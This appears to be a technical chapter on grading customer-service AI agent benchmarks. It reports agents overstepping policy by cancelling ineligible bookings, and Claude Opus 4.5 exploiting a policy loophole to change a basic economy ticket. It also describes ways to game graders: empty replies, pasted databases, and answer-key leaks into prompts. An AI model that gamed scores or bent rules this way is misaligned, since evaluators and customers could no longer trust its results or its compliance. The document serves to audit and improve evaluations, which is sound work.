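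If the audit finds critical errors, the builder should use the same rule to exclude or repeat runs whether the agent passed or failed. Repeating only the failures would give the agent extra chances and inflate its score.

Finally, the builder should have people play the customer in a smaller set of tasks, with the same agent, tools and grader. Zhou and colleagues recommend covering every domain and a range of difficulty, and reporting whether agents rank the same with people as with simulated customers. The sample size needed depends on the size of the difference the builder wants to detect. With 100 independent conversations and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large gap between people and simulated customers, but not to distinguish two similar agents.

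The participants should resemble the company's customers in age, language and experience with technology. Some could choose their own goals based on an invented account's order history, which would avoid forgotten instructions. Someone would then have to work out the correct final records for each conversation by hand.

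## Grading by the final records, and the errors this lets through

When an episode ends, the environment holds a transcript and a set of records that the agent may have changed. Final-state grading compares these records with those a correct episode would have left, and makes little use of the transcript. This method is easy to run and gives repeatable results, and an agent can't pass by claiming to have issued a refund when it hasn't. However, any mistake in the expected records makes the scores wrong too.

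### The reward in τ-bench

τ-bench gives each episode the reward

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the task author listed. The factors are multiplied, so the result is 1 only if both are 1.

The answer key lists the write calls that a correct agent would make. The grader runs these calls on a fresh copy of the starting records to produce the expected database for comparison.

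The shopper described earlier can either return a water bottle or exchange a pet bed and an office chair. She wants whichever saves more money and asks to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04, and the exchange would save her $41.64. The key therefore contains one write, the return of the bottle, and two required strings, "54.04" and "41.64".

| What the agent does | *r*_action | *r*_output | Reward |
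|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both amounts and returns the bottle after she agrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle at once and quotes only the refund | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts and claims to have returned the bottle, but makes no call | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts and returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

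The last agent broke the shop's rule on consent and still passed, because the database does not record whether the customer agreed. The text check is also crude. An agent that swapped the two amounts and told the customer the exchange would save $54.04 would pass as long as it returned the bottle.

The agent can look up one order or ten before it acts, because read calls don't change the records. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly success in τ-bench depends on each kind of call. They compared the number of calls in each episode with the number in a successful one. For three models, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, while each extra or missing read cut them by at most 19%. They sensibly conclude that safeguards should concentrate on writes. But the grading method guarantees part of the result, because an unwanted write usually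 makes the final database differ from the expected one, while an unnecessary read never does.

### Why each task needs exactly one outcome

Comparing the final database with a single expected one works only if the task has a single correct result. Suppose a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two cards on file. One agent charges the first card and another charges the second. Both have done what she asked, but only the agent whose charge matches the expected database will pass.

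Cuadron and colleagues give this as an example of a common fault. They found that 31 of τ-bench's 50 airline scripts and 53 of its 115 retail scripts lacked necessary detail. When a script lacks such detail, an agent can pass or fail the task by guessing, which adds noise to the score.

To remove the ambiguity, the author drafts a script and an answer key, runs an agent on the task several times and reads the episodes that failed. If the agent broke a rule, the task stays as it is. If the agent made a reasonable choice that the key doesn't allow, the author has three possible repairs:

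- Add the missing preference to the script, such as the last four digits of the card.
- Change the starting records so that only one choice exists, for example by deleting the second card.
- Accept more than one final database.

τ-bench mainly used the script, which is why its simulated customers have such complete preferences, with a fallback for every refusal. Real customers are vaguer, and a longer script gives the simulated customer more details to get wrong.

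In their corrected version of the tasks, Cuadron and colleagues sometimes allowed several outcomes. The original key for one airline task accepted only a booking with no checked bags, and the corrected key also accepts a booking with three free bags. They also listed several permitted orders for the same set of changes. With final-state grading, this should matter only if the records preserve the order of the changes, as a payment history does.

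### Comparing the tables before and after

An exact match is too strict for some fields. Two correct runs may save a record at different times, or describe the same problem in different words. Agent-Diff handles this by grading the changes instead of the whole database. Pysklo and colleagues copy every table before and after the episode and sort the differences into three groups:

- Added: records that exist only in the later copy.
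- Deleted: records that exist only in the earlier copy.
- Modified: pairs (*x*, *x′*) with the same ID but *x* ≠ *x′*.

The task author then writes assertions about these changes. Each assertion names a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. A condition can require an exact value or only a phrase somewhere in the text. The author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

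Let *A* be the set of assertions, *F* the ignored fields and Δ*S* the set of all changes. The agent passes if

1. every assertion in *A* holds, and
2. every change in Δ*S* either matches an assertion in *A* or affects only fields in *F*.

Under the second condition, the unexplained-change rule, the agent fails if it makes a change that the assertions don't describe. In one task, there are two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder and add the tag "Latin_America" to the other if it mentions Argentina. The assertions would describe one deleted file and one new tag. If the agent also renames a folder, it fails, even though it did everything the user asked.

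Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state, not unrelated changes. This seems to be wrong, because τ-bench compares the entire database, and any unrelated change would make the comparison fail. Their method does improve on τ-bench by tolerating harmless differences and showing which change caused a failure. But it depends on well-written assertions. For example, an assertion that requires only that a message contain "Friday" will accept a message that says "not Friday".

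Matching phrases isn't enough to grade free text. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, has 104 tasks in which the agent writes Chinese text into the records. Its grader compares everything except 24 named text fields exactly, and uses a language model only to judge the written text, which code can't easily check. The model rejects text with invented facts, the wrong intent, a missing value or no clear subject, but accepts differences in wording and detail.

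### Task contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench

Final records can't show whether an agent looked up the customer before issuing a refund, or whether it tried to open a stranger's account and the tool refused. CRM-Agent-Bench also checks the agent's calls and replies. Each of its 555 tasks has a contract, a list of conditions from six families: required calls, their arguments, their order, the content of the reply, the final state, and prohibited actions, arguments or changes.

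For task *i*, let *D*ᵢ be the set of checks in the contract. Each check *c* returns 1 or 0 for the transcript τᵢ and the final state *x*_T. The result is their product:

*Y*ᵢ = ∏ *c*(τᵢ, *x*_T), over all *c* in *D*ᵢ

Code performs all the checks except those on the content of replies, which a fixed language model grades by reading the customer's instructions and the agent's messages. The model can't override the results of the other checks. A required call counts only if it succeeded, but a prohibited call counts against the agent even if the tool rejected it. The contract can therefore detect an attempted violation that left no trace in the records.

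Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 83.6% of tasks, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano tied for last at 64.3%. The top eight were within three percentage points of one another, a difference of 16 tasks. Since the main ranking used one run per task, most of the order within that group is weak evidence of which systems are better.

Success also varied widely by type of work, which the overall figure does not show. The average was 90.2% on onboarding tasks but 56.4% on customer support. GPT-4.1 Nano passed 81.1% of retail tasks but only 32.0% of support tasks. A company that wants a support agent would learn more from the support scores than from the overall ranking. Cost varied even more than success. Among the thirteen systems with a listed price, a full run cost between $2.14 and $191, and the top-ranked system cost about $16.

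Contracts also help to explain failures. On the 165 tasks with a prohibition, systems obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but fulfilled the whole contract in only 66.8%. In nearly three quarters of the failed attempts, the agent obeyed every prohibition but failed another part of the task. Someone who saw only the 66.8% might conclude that the agents often broke the rules.

These extra checks can reject a correct solution. If a contract requires a particular lookup and the agent finds the same information elsewhere, the agent fails despite leaving the right records. The paper assigns each failure one main cause, and the most common for all sixteen systems was a mismatch between required and actual calls. Some of those mismatches may be faults in the contracts, because Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution passes each task, which doesn't show that other correct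 solutions pass too.

### An agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can pass these tasks by returning empty replies. Such an agent scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where the paper cites 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

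An agent that pastes the whole database into its replies can pass a few more tasks. For 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text appears word for word in the records, so the grader will find it in the pasted text.

Later versions may have more tasks that require no writes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts 24 of 50 tasks in which the reference solution changes no records. An agent that does nothing wouldn't necessarily pass all 24, because some may require text in the reply.

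These tasks are legitimate, because an airline needs an agent that refuses forbidden changes and leaves the booking as it was. But the grader can't distinguish an agent that understood the rule from one that crashed, which makes the airline score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% has passed 25 of the 50 tasks. These could be the 19 that a silent agent would pass and only 6 of the other 31, in which case the agent would be nearly useless to customers with valid requests.

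The simplest remedy is to report the two kinds of task separately. A builder can also require evidence of understanding, such as a lookup of the ticket and a reply that gives the correct reason for refusing. Or the builder can write tasks in pairs, such as one where the customer booked the flight 20 hours ago and may cancel it, and another where she booked it 30 hours ago and may not. If the agent must pass both to earn a point, it can't score by always refusing or always agreeing.

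### Wrong answer keys

People write the answer keys, and the keys sometimes violate the company's own policy. Cuadron and colleagues describe a retail task in which the key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version. In an airline task, the key includes a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows a certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that correctly withheld the certificate failed.

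They estimated that such errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They reviewed every task, corrected the keys and added missing details to the scripts. Three models then had these average scores over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
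| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original gaps between the models were small enough to be chance, but the corrected gaps are much larger, so the faulty tasks had obscured a real difference. Faulty tasks can lower some models' scores more than others'. For example, a model that follows the written policy more faithfully can lose more points when the answer key contradicts that policy.

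The corrected scripts also account for part of the improvement, because they tell the simulated customer more and leave the agent less ambiguity to resolve. Companies need agents that can ask a customer which card she means, and a test that removes such situations no longer measures that skill. Scores with the corrected keys and the original scripts would be useful.

Researchers at Princeton removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems. Some have wrong keys or vague scripts, and others have dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible. The 13 agents on the leaderboard for all 50 tasks average 44%, and the 13 on Princeton's leaderboard for the remaining 26 average 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed about a quarter of the faulty tasks.

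An agent can still pass a faulty task. The best agent scored 58.8% on the full set, and it could have earned at most 52% from the clean tasks alone. Removing the faulty tasks is quick, but it leaves only 26, so each one is worth almost four percentage points. The removed tasks may also have been harder than average for legitimate reasons, in which case grading errors don't explain some of the increase in scores.

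The README for τ³-Bench, by Barres and colleagues, credits the SABER analysis for the benchmark's more than 75 task fixes, which include removing incorrect expected actions, clarifying instructions, fixing impossible constraints and adding missing fallbacks. In their announcement, Barres and colleagues also mention contributions from Anthropic, whose models the benchmark tests. This is legitimate, since a developer that studies its model's failures is well placed to find wrong answer keys. But developers have more reason to report a key that wrongly fails their model than one that wrongly passes it, so fixes based on their reports will tend to raise scores.

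The fixes also make old and new scores hard to compare. The τ²- and τ³-Bench packages share a name and can't be installed together, according to EvalScope, a tool for running evaluations. An evaluator should therefore publish the exact version with the score.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

Sometimes the policy can reasonably be read in two ways, and the agent follows one while the answer key is based on the other. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking, and the correct response under the answer key is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead used the gap in the rules described earlier, upgrading the ticket to a higher cabin and then changing the flights. It failed the task because the final records didn't match the key.

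Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model discusses such behaviour under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". In announcing the model, Anthropic called this solution legitimate and said the benchmark did not account for it. The company added that, in other settings, finding a way around intended limits could count as gaming the rules.

The failing grade is defensible. Basic economy is cheap because the ticket is inflexible, and the ban on changes has little force if agents routinely tell customers how to avoid it. A manager who discovered this would probably want to know why the agent hadn't asked first. An agent that looks for loopholes in a refund policy might also look for them in a policy that protects other customers.

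But every step followed the written rules, and the customer paid for the upgrade. The agent had no manager to ask and no information about the airline's intentions beyond the policy. Cuadron and colleagues appear to read the policy the same way, since their correction of another task treats upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing its flights as compliant.

The grade seems harder to defend the more the score is meant to measure rule-following. If two careful readers can disagree about which outcome the rules permit, the task has no single permitted outcome, and the grade depends on whether the agent guesses what the task's author intended.

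The policy's original wording makes it impossible to tell whether an agent that uses the upgrade would still do so if the policy explicitly banned it. A builder could find out by running the task with two clearer versions of the policy. One would say that basic economy bookings can't be changed even after an upgrade, so the same calls would be a violation. The other would say that customers may upgrade first, so refusing to help would be a mistake. An agent that uses the upgrade only when the policy permits it is following instructions, while one that uses it despite the ban is a safety concern.

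### Comparing databases, model judges and people

A company that monitors a live agent usually has no answer key for each conversation, so it commonly uses a judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests whether judges' verdicts match those of final-state grading.

The study used 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Im scored all of them with τ²-bench's own grader and with GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, which was run once with the company's policy and once without it. A fourth method, called the write check here, used no model. It compared whether the task called for any write with whether the agent made one.

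The judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read an episode twice, but it agreed with the database grader on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database grader failed. The judge's high consistency therefore did not mean that its verdicts were right.

To check which verdicts were correct, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's result. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the records. Im then gave the same episodes to stronger judges. The agreement figures below cover only how the agent handled the request, and Im weighted them to represent all 2,160 episodes.

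| Grader | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

The 11 forbidden writes were changes that the agent should have refused to make. In one episode, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. The agent cancelled it anyway and the conversation ended pleasantly, so the judge passed the episode. Even with the policy, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy caught every forbidden write, but only by rejecting most episodes, including 40 of the 55 that people considered correct in every respect.

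The write check caught every forbidden write, but it couldn't have missed any. An episode entered that group only if the task called for no write and the agent made one, which is the condition the check detects. Its low rate of false alarms is better evidence in its favour. Its main weakness is that it ignores the content of a write. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the records. In 25 of these, the agent was supposed to make a write but got its content or timing wrong.

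The judges also had less information than the database grader and the write check, which both used the answer key, at least to determine whether the task called for a write. A company could specify this in advance for some requests, but it often depends on the details of the booking. Eligibility rules written in code don't need an answer key. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a set of such rules flagged 48 episodes, 44 of which had failed. The flagged episodes included 28 of the 41 in which the agent's only error was an extra write.

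The database comparison matched human judgments most often, but by Im's weighted estimates it still wrongly passed 7.0% of all episodes and wrongly failed 11.2%. These errors partly cancel out, so the measured overall success rate was about four percentage points too low. Wrong answer keys and tasks with several acceptable outcomes could explain some of the wrongly failed episodes.

Some policy violations pass because the final records are correct. Im cites a study of the same airline domain by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in which 8% to 17% of calls that changed the records violated the policy even though the final state matched the key. For example, an agent might cancel a booking that happens to be eligible without checking, but it would also cancel one that didn't qualify.

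Policy compliance was difficult to judge, even for people. The two reviewers initially agreed on 65% of episodes, and on 74% after clarifying the criterion. No automatic grader did better than a rule that labels every episode compliant. Without a clearer standard, it is hard to measure how well any grader judges policy compliance.

The study has other limits. The two reviewers were the author and a colleague. Eleven forbidden writes are too few to estimate a judge's error rate precisely, and all the judges were OpenAI models. More recent judges may do better. The result is still a good reason to test a judge on known violations before trusting it.

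### How to audit a grader

Zhu and colleagues set three requirements for grading by comparing states. The grader should accept every outcome a successful agent could reach, it should check records the agent had no reason to touch, and the tasks should be complex enough that trivial changes can't pass. They also describe an audit of CVE-Bench, a test of agents that attack websites. The benchmark gave credit for one type of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. This error alone raised measured performance by 32.5%.

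For a simulated company, a builder can carry out the audit as follows.

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the answer key to work out the correct final records from the policy, the starting records and the customer's script. If the two answers differ, either the key is wrong or the task is ambiguous. Then run the key's calls on a fresh copy of the records and confirm that they pass.

2. Run agents that deserve to fail. One should do nothing, one should transfer every customer to a human, and one should paste everything it can read into its replies. Publish their scores next to those of the real agents, and inspect every task they pass.

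3. Take the final records of a successful episode and introduce one error at a time. Change the payment method, charge for a free bag, issue the refund twice or edit another customer's order. The grader should fail every altered version.

4. Test correct alternatives. Make the same changes in a different order, phrase a note differently and try any other outcome that the policy allows. If the grader rejects one of these, either the author should revise the task or the grader should accept the alternative.

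5. Have people review a random sample of passed episodes and a random sample of failed ones without seeing the grades. If reviewers find no mistakes in 100 passed episodes, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 3%. It's also worth reading every task that the strongest agents fail and weaker ones pass, since this pattern often points to a wrong key.

6. If a model judges any part of the result, test it on episodes with known violations and on episodes that people consider correct, and report both error rates. Save the exact input it receives. Im also tried a model that reviewed each write before it took effect, and in one retail episode it rejected a legitimate change five times. It couldn't confirm the order's status because the software had cut the tool's result at 800 characters, and the status began at character 950.

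7. Give each corrected version of the tasks a new number. If only the answer key has changed, regrade the saved final records of every agent, not just those of the agent whose failure exposed the fault. If the script, the policy or a tool has changed, run the episodes again, because the agent and the customer might have acted differently.

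## Repeated runs, leaked tasks and what a score means over time

When evaluators run each task several times, they can combine the results in two ways, which give very different impressions of the same agent.

### pass^k and pass@k

pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench. pass@k, which comes from tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises.

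Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The standard estimates for that task are

pass^k = choose(*c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − choose(*n* − *c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

where choose(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Since only two runs failed, every group of four includes a success, and pass@4 is 100%.

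A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power *k*. Here it gives (6/8)⁴, or about 32%. This estimate tends to be too high, especially when *n* is not much larger than *k*. Li and colleagues still use it for Thinkingbox because the standard estimate gives zero to any task with fewer than *k* successes. For example, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores zero on pass^20 under the standard estimate and 36% under the simpler one. The choice of estimate affects published figures. GPT-5.4's pass^20 is 30.6% in the Thinkingbox paper but 25.3% in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. The lower figure matches the share of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs.

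pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer keeps the code that passes the tests. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt, since its first refund takes effect immediately. A failed attempt can also be hard to spot. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had made at least one write call and finished normally, with no error in the last tool result.

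### How precise a score is

If an agent passes 70% of 50 tasks in a single run, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, 13 points either way. The agent's success rate on a much larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be from 57% to 83%.

Many published rankings have this much uncertainty. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard from researchers at Princeton, reports one run per agent on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The top eight entries range from 48% to 56%, a difference of four tasks, so their order could easily be due to chance.

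Running the same tasks again helps less than one might expect. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, Li and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*

Here τ² measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and *v* is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. If an agent had a 70% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, running each task eight times instead of once would cut the margin of error from 13 points to 4.5. If it always passed 35 tasks and always failed the other 15, the extra runs wouldn't reduce the margin, and the evaluator would need more tasks.

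Real agents fall between these extremes. After 20 runs of each task, Claude Opus 5's average on Thinkingbox has a standard error of 1.9 points; with a single run, it would have been about 2.1. For Kimi-K3, the extra runs reduced the standard error from about 2.2 points to 1.6. Repeated runs are mainly useful for showing which tasks an agent can do reliably.

### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.5% on one run to 47.5% on all twenty, and Kimi-K3 falls from 57.4% to 17.6%. The two pass^20 figures don't seem to come from the same estimate, although the paper gives only one. Opus 5's figure equals the share of tasks it passed every time, 241 of 507. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks every time, or 13.4%, so its 17.6% must come from the simpler estimate. Counting tasks gives a fairer comparison:

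| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5's failures cluster in certain tasks. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks twenty times in a row. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would do so on a given task with probability 0.665²⁰, about 0.03%, and probably would not have done so on any of the 507. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 62% of its failed runs, while the 31 tasks Kimi-K3 never passed account for only 14% of Kimi-K3's failed runs.

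GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra is much more predictable, which matters more to a company than the averages do. A company using Astra could try to identify the kinds of request it always fails and send those to staff. With Kimi-K3, most kinds of request sometimes fail, so someone would have to check far more of the results.

Some of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed may be faulty, but probably not most of them. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 75 of those 106. An agent may also fail a task every time because a tool behaves unexpectedly and the agent can't handle the resulting error. In one failed run, an employee with read-only access to an application asked for write access after a promotion. The tool rejected the agent's request because the employee already had access, and the agent never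 found a way around this.

Opus 5's pass^20 score of 47.5% is its average chance of handling the same request correctly twenty times. Its chance of serving twenty different customers without a mistake would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, if their requests were a random sample of the benchmark's tasks.

Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* runs each of its 80 data-analysis tasks five times. Inkling 2 Small has the highest average, at 71.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5, at 62.5%. Consistency alone would be a misleading measure, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is also consistent. On *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's leaderboard for the airline tasks without known faults, one agent scores 0.69 for consistent outcomes with 32.1% accuracy, and another scores 0.46 with 73.8%.

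### How scores lose their meaning

τ-bench's tasks and answer keys are public, so they can end up in the data that developers use to train models. A model that has seen a task may know which of a customer's two cards the answer key charges, and can then pass without asking her. Outsiders can rarely prove that this has happened. Princeton encrypts the transcripts that people can download from its leaderboard, presumably to keep them out of training data.

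Test answers can also reach an agent through its own code. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an agent from τ-bench's official repository. The agent's prompt contained worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. Princeton removed the agent's results from its leaderboard in December 2025. Anyone else who used the official code could have unknowingly published inflated scores, so it's worth comparing an agent's prompt with the test tasks before running it.

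Training in the same environment can raise a score without any leak. Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox to train three Qwen models on tasks that were not in the test. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training makes the behaviour in the more successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, so they chose mostly tasks that the model passed some of the time.

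After training on a pool of only 187 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 51.7% to 60.8%, overtaking GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved from 5.7% to 13.3%. Most of its gain came from retail, where its score rose from 19.9% to 41.9%. It gained only about one point each on the bank and the consulting firm.

These gains are real and would benefit a company that deploys an agent on the same systems. But the trained model has practised with the sandbox's tools, simulated customer and grader, while GPT-6 Astra may never have encountered them, so their scores are no longer a fair comparison of general ability. The smaller model's uneven gains also give reason to doubt that the improvement would carry over to an unfamiliar business.

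### Private tasks

One response is to keep the test tasks secret. Zapier, a company that connects business software, has a private set of 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) presents an independent leaderboard for this set. The main score is the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking any business rules. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Bench's banking domain with this test in its overall index of model ability, partly to prevent gaming.

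When a test's tasks are secret, outsiders can't check the answer keys. Public access helped people find the errors in more than 75 of τ-bench's tasks, and a private test could contain just as many. Private tasks also don't stay completely secret, because evaluators have to send them to the developer's servers to test a model that runs there. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the tasks, but outsiders have to trust that the developer complies.

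### Regenerated tasks

Another response is to replace the tasks regularly. *A Matter of TASTE*, from May 2026, describes a program that generates new tasks for τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom operator. People usually write a customer's story first and then work out the tool calls that solve it. TASTE starts with the tool calls:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the previous two. A language model judges whether each sequence could occur in a realistic case. The statistical model then favours patterns from plausible sequences and avoids those from implausible ones, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it.
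2. The program groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and picks one from each group, so that the tasks differ from one another.
3. A language model writes a customer script and database records for each chosen sequence. An agent then attempts the task with partial hints, which consist of the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments missing. The program discards tasks that the agent can't solve.
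4. Another model makes each task harder. It can make the customer vague or uncooperative and add misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

When tested on tasks of known quality, the agent with hints accepted none of the eight faulty airline tasks, and 97% of the retail tasks it accepted were valid. It also rejected about a fifth of the valid tasks, but this does little harm because new ones are cheap to generate. The full set of 278 cost $725.

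Gemini-3-Flash's average telecom score, over two customer models, fell from 0.92 on the original tasks to 0.58 on the new ones. The table gives the telecom results for all six agents with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer:

| Agent | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
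| Qwen-32B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from second place to first, so the original scores poorly predicted which agent would do best on the new tasks.

*A Matter of TASTE* attributes the falls to saturation and argues that high scores on the original tasks often don't reflect robust ability. Memorisation of those tasks could also contribute, but the experiment can't separate either cause from the added difficulty. On airline and retail tasks, step 4 alone lowered the success of two agents by 36% to 55%. With the same customer model, Gemini-3-Flash's total fall in those domains was about 50%, so the added obstacles could account for most of it. A better test for memorisation would use new tasks that are as difficult as the old ones. A model that did much worse on the new tasks would probably have learned the old ones in training.

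### A harder bank

A third response is to build a domain that current agents find difficult. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the bank domain in τ³-Bench, where the bank's rules are spread over 698 documents. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and about 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find their names and arguments there before it can use them.

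In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that doesn't find the rules will freeze the card as asked and fail the task.

In March 2026, the best agent used GPT-5.2 and succeeded 25.5% of the time. By May, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, and the best model's pass^4 had risen from 9.3% to 20.6%. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. First and third place differ by less than one task in 97.

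Changes in the tests may explain part of this rise. In March, Shi and colleagues compared several fixed search methods, while in May each model could choose among keyword search, search by meaning and command-line tools. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a newer version of the banking tasks and updated its grading models, which slightly raised scores across the affected tests.

Still, better agents probably account for most of it. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more specific. The agents also seem to have become better at applying the rules. In March, when Shi and colleagues gave agents the right documents, the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 39.7% of the time. The leading agents in December did better, even though they had to find the documents themselves.

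### Why harder need not mean more realistic

A benchmark meant to tell the best agents apart needs tasks that some of them fail. This can conflict with the goal of representing a company's ordinary work.

TASTE tried two models for making the tasks harder and chose the one that lowered success rates more. Real customers can be vague or uncooperative, but nobody measured how often, so the share of such customers in the new tasks is arbitrary. The new tasks also use the tools more evenly than the original tasks did. This tests more combinations of tools, but a real airline probably gets thousands of similar requests and few unusual ones.

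The bank's scripts also steer conversations towards unusual situations. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, she may then say that one was in her jacket pocket. This is a good test of whether an agent can adapt. But an agent that passes half of such tasks might resolve a much larger share of a real bank's requests, many of which could be as simple as a question about a fee.

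A benchmark can be harder than real work in one respect and easier in another. Thinkingbox has demanding workflows, but its simulated customers never change their goals, misremember a fact or lose patience. To estimate how many of its own requests an agent could handle, a company should sample tasks from its records in proportion to how often they occur. It can keep a separate set of hard cases to test for rare but serious mistakes.

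### What a report of a score must state

The names of the model and benchmark aren't enough to identify a result. Microsoft reports a score of 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Thinkingbox, while the paper reports 32.1%. *TAU-bench Airline* has two entries for o4-mini with high reasoning effort, one at 56% and one at 18%. Different agent code probably explains the gap between the two o4-mini scores, since Kapoor and colleagues tested both specialised and general-purpose agents on these tasks.

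A report should therefore include at least the following:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the tasks, policy and grader | Corrections can raise or lower scores even if the agent hasn't changed |
| Customer model and its settings | DeepSeek-3.1 scored 0.53 on the original telecom tasks with one customer model and 0.80 with another |
| Agent code, including the prompt, tools and reasoning effort | The same model can do much better or worse with different code |
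| Exact model, provider and date | Some providers replace a model without changing the name that users call |
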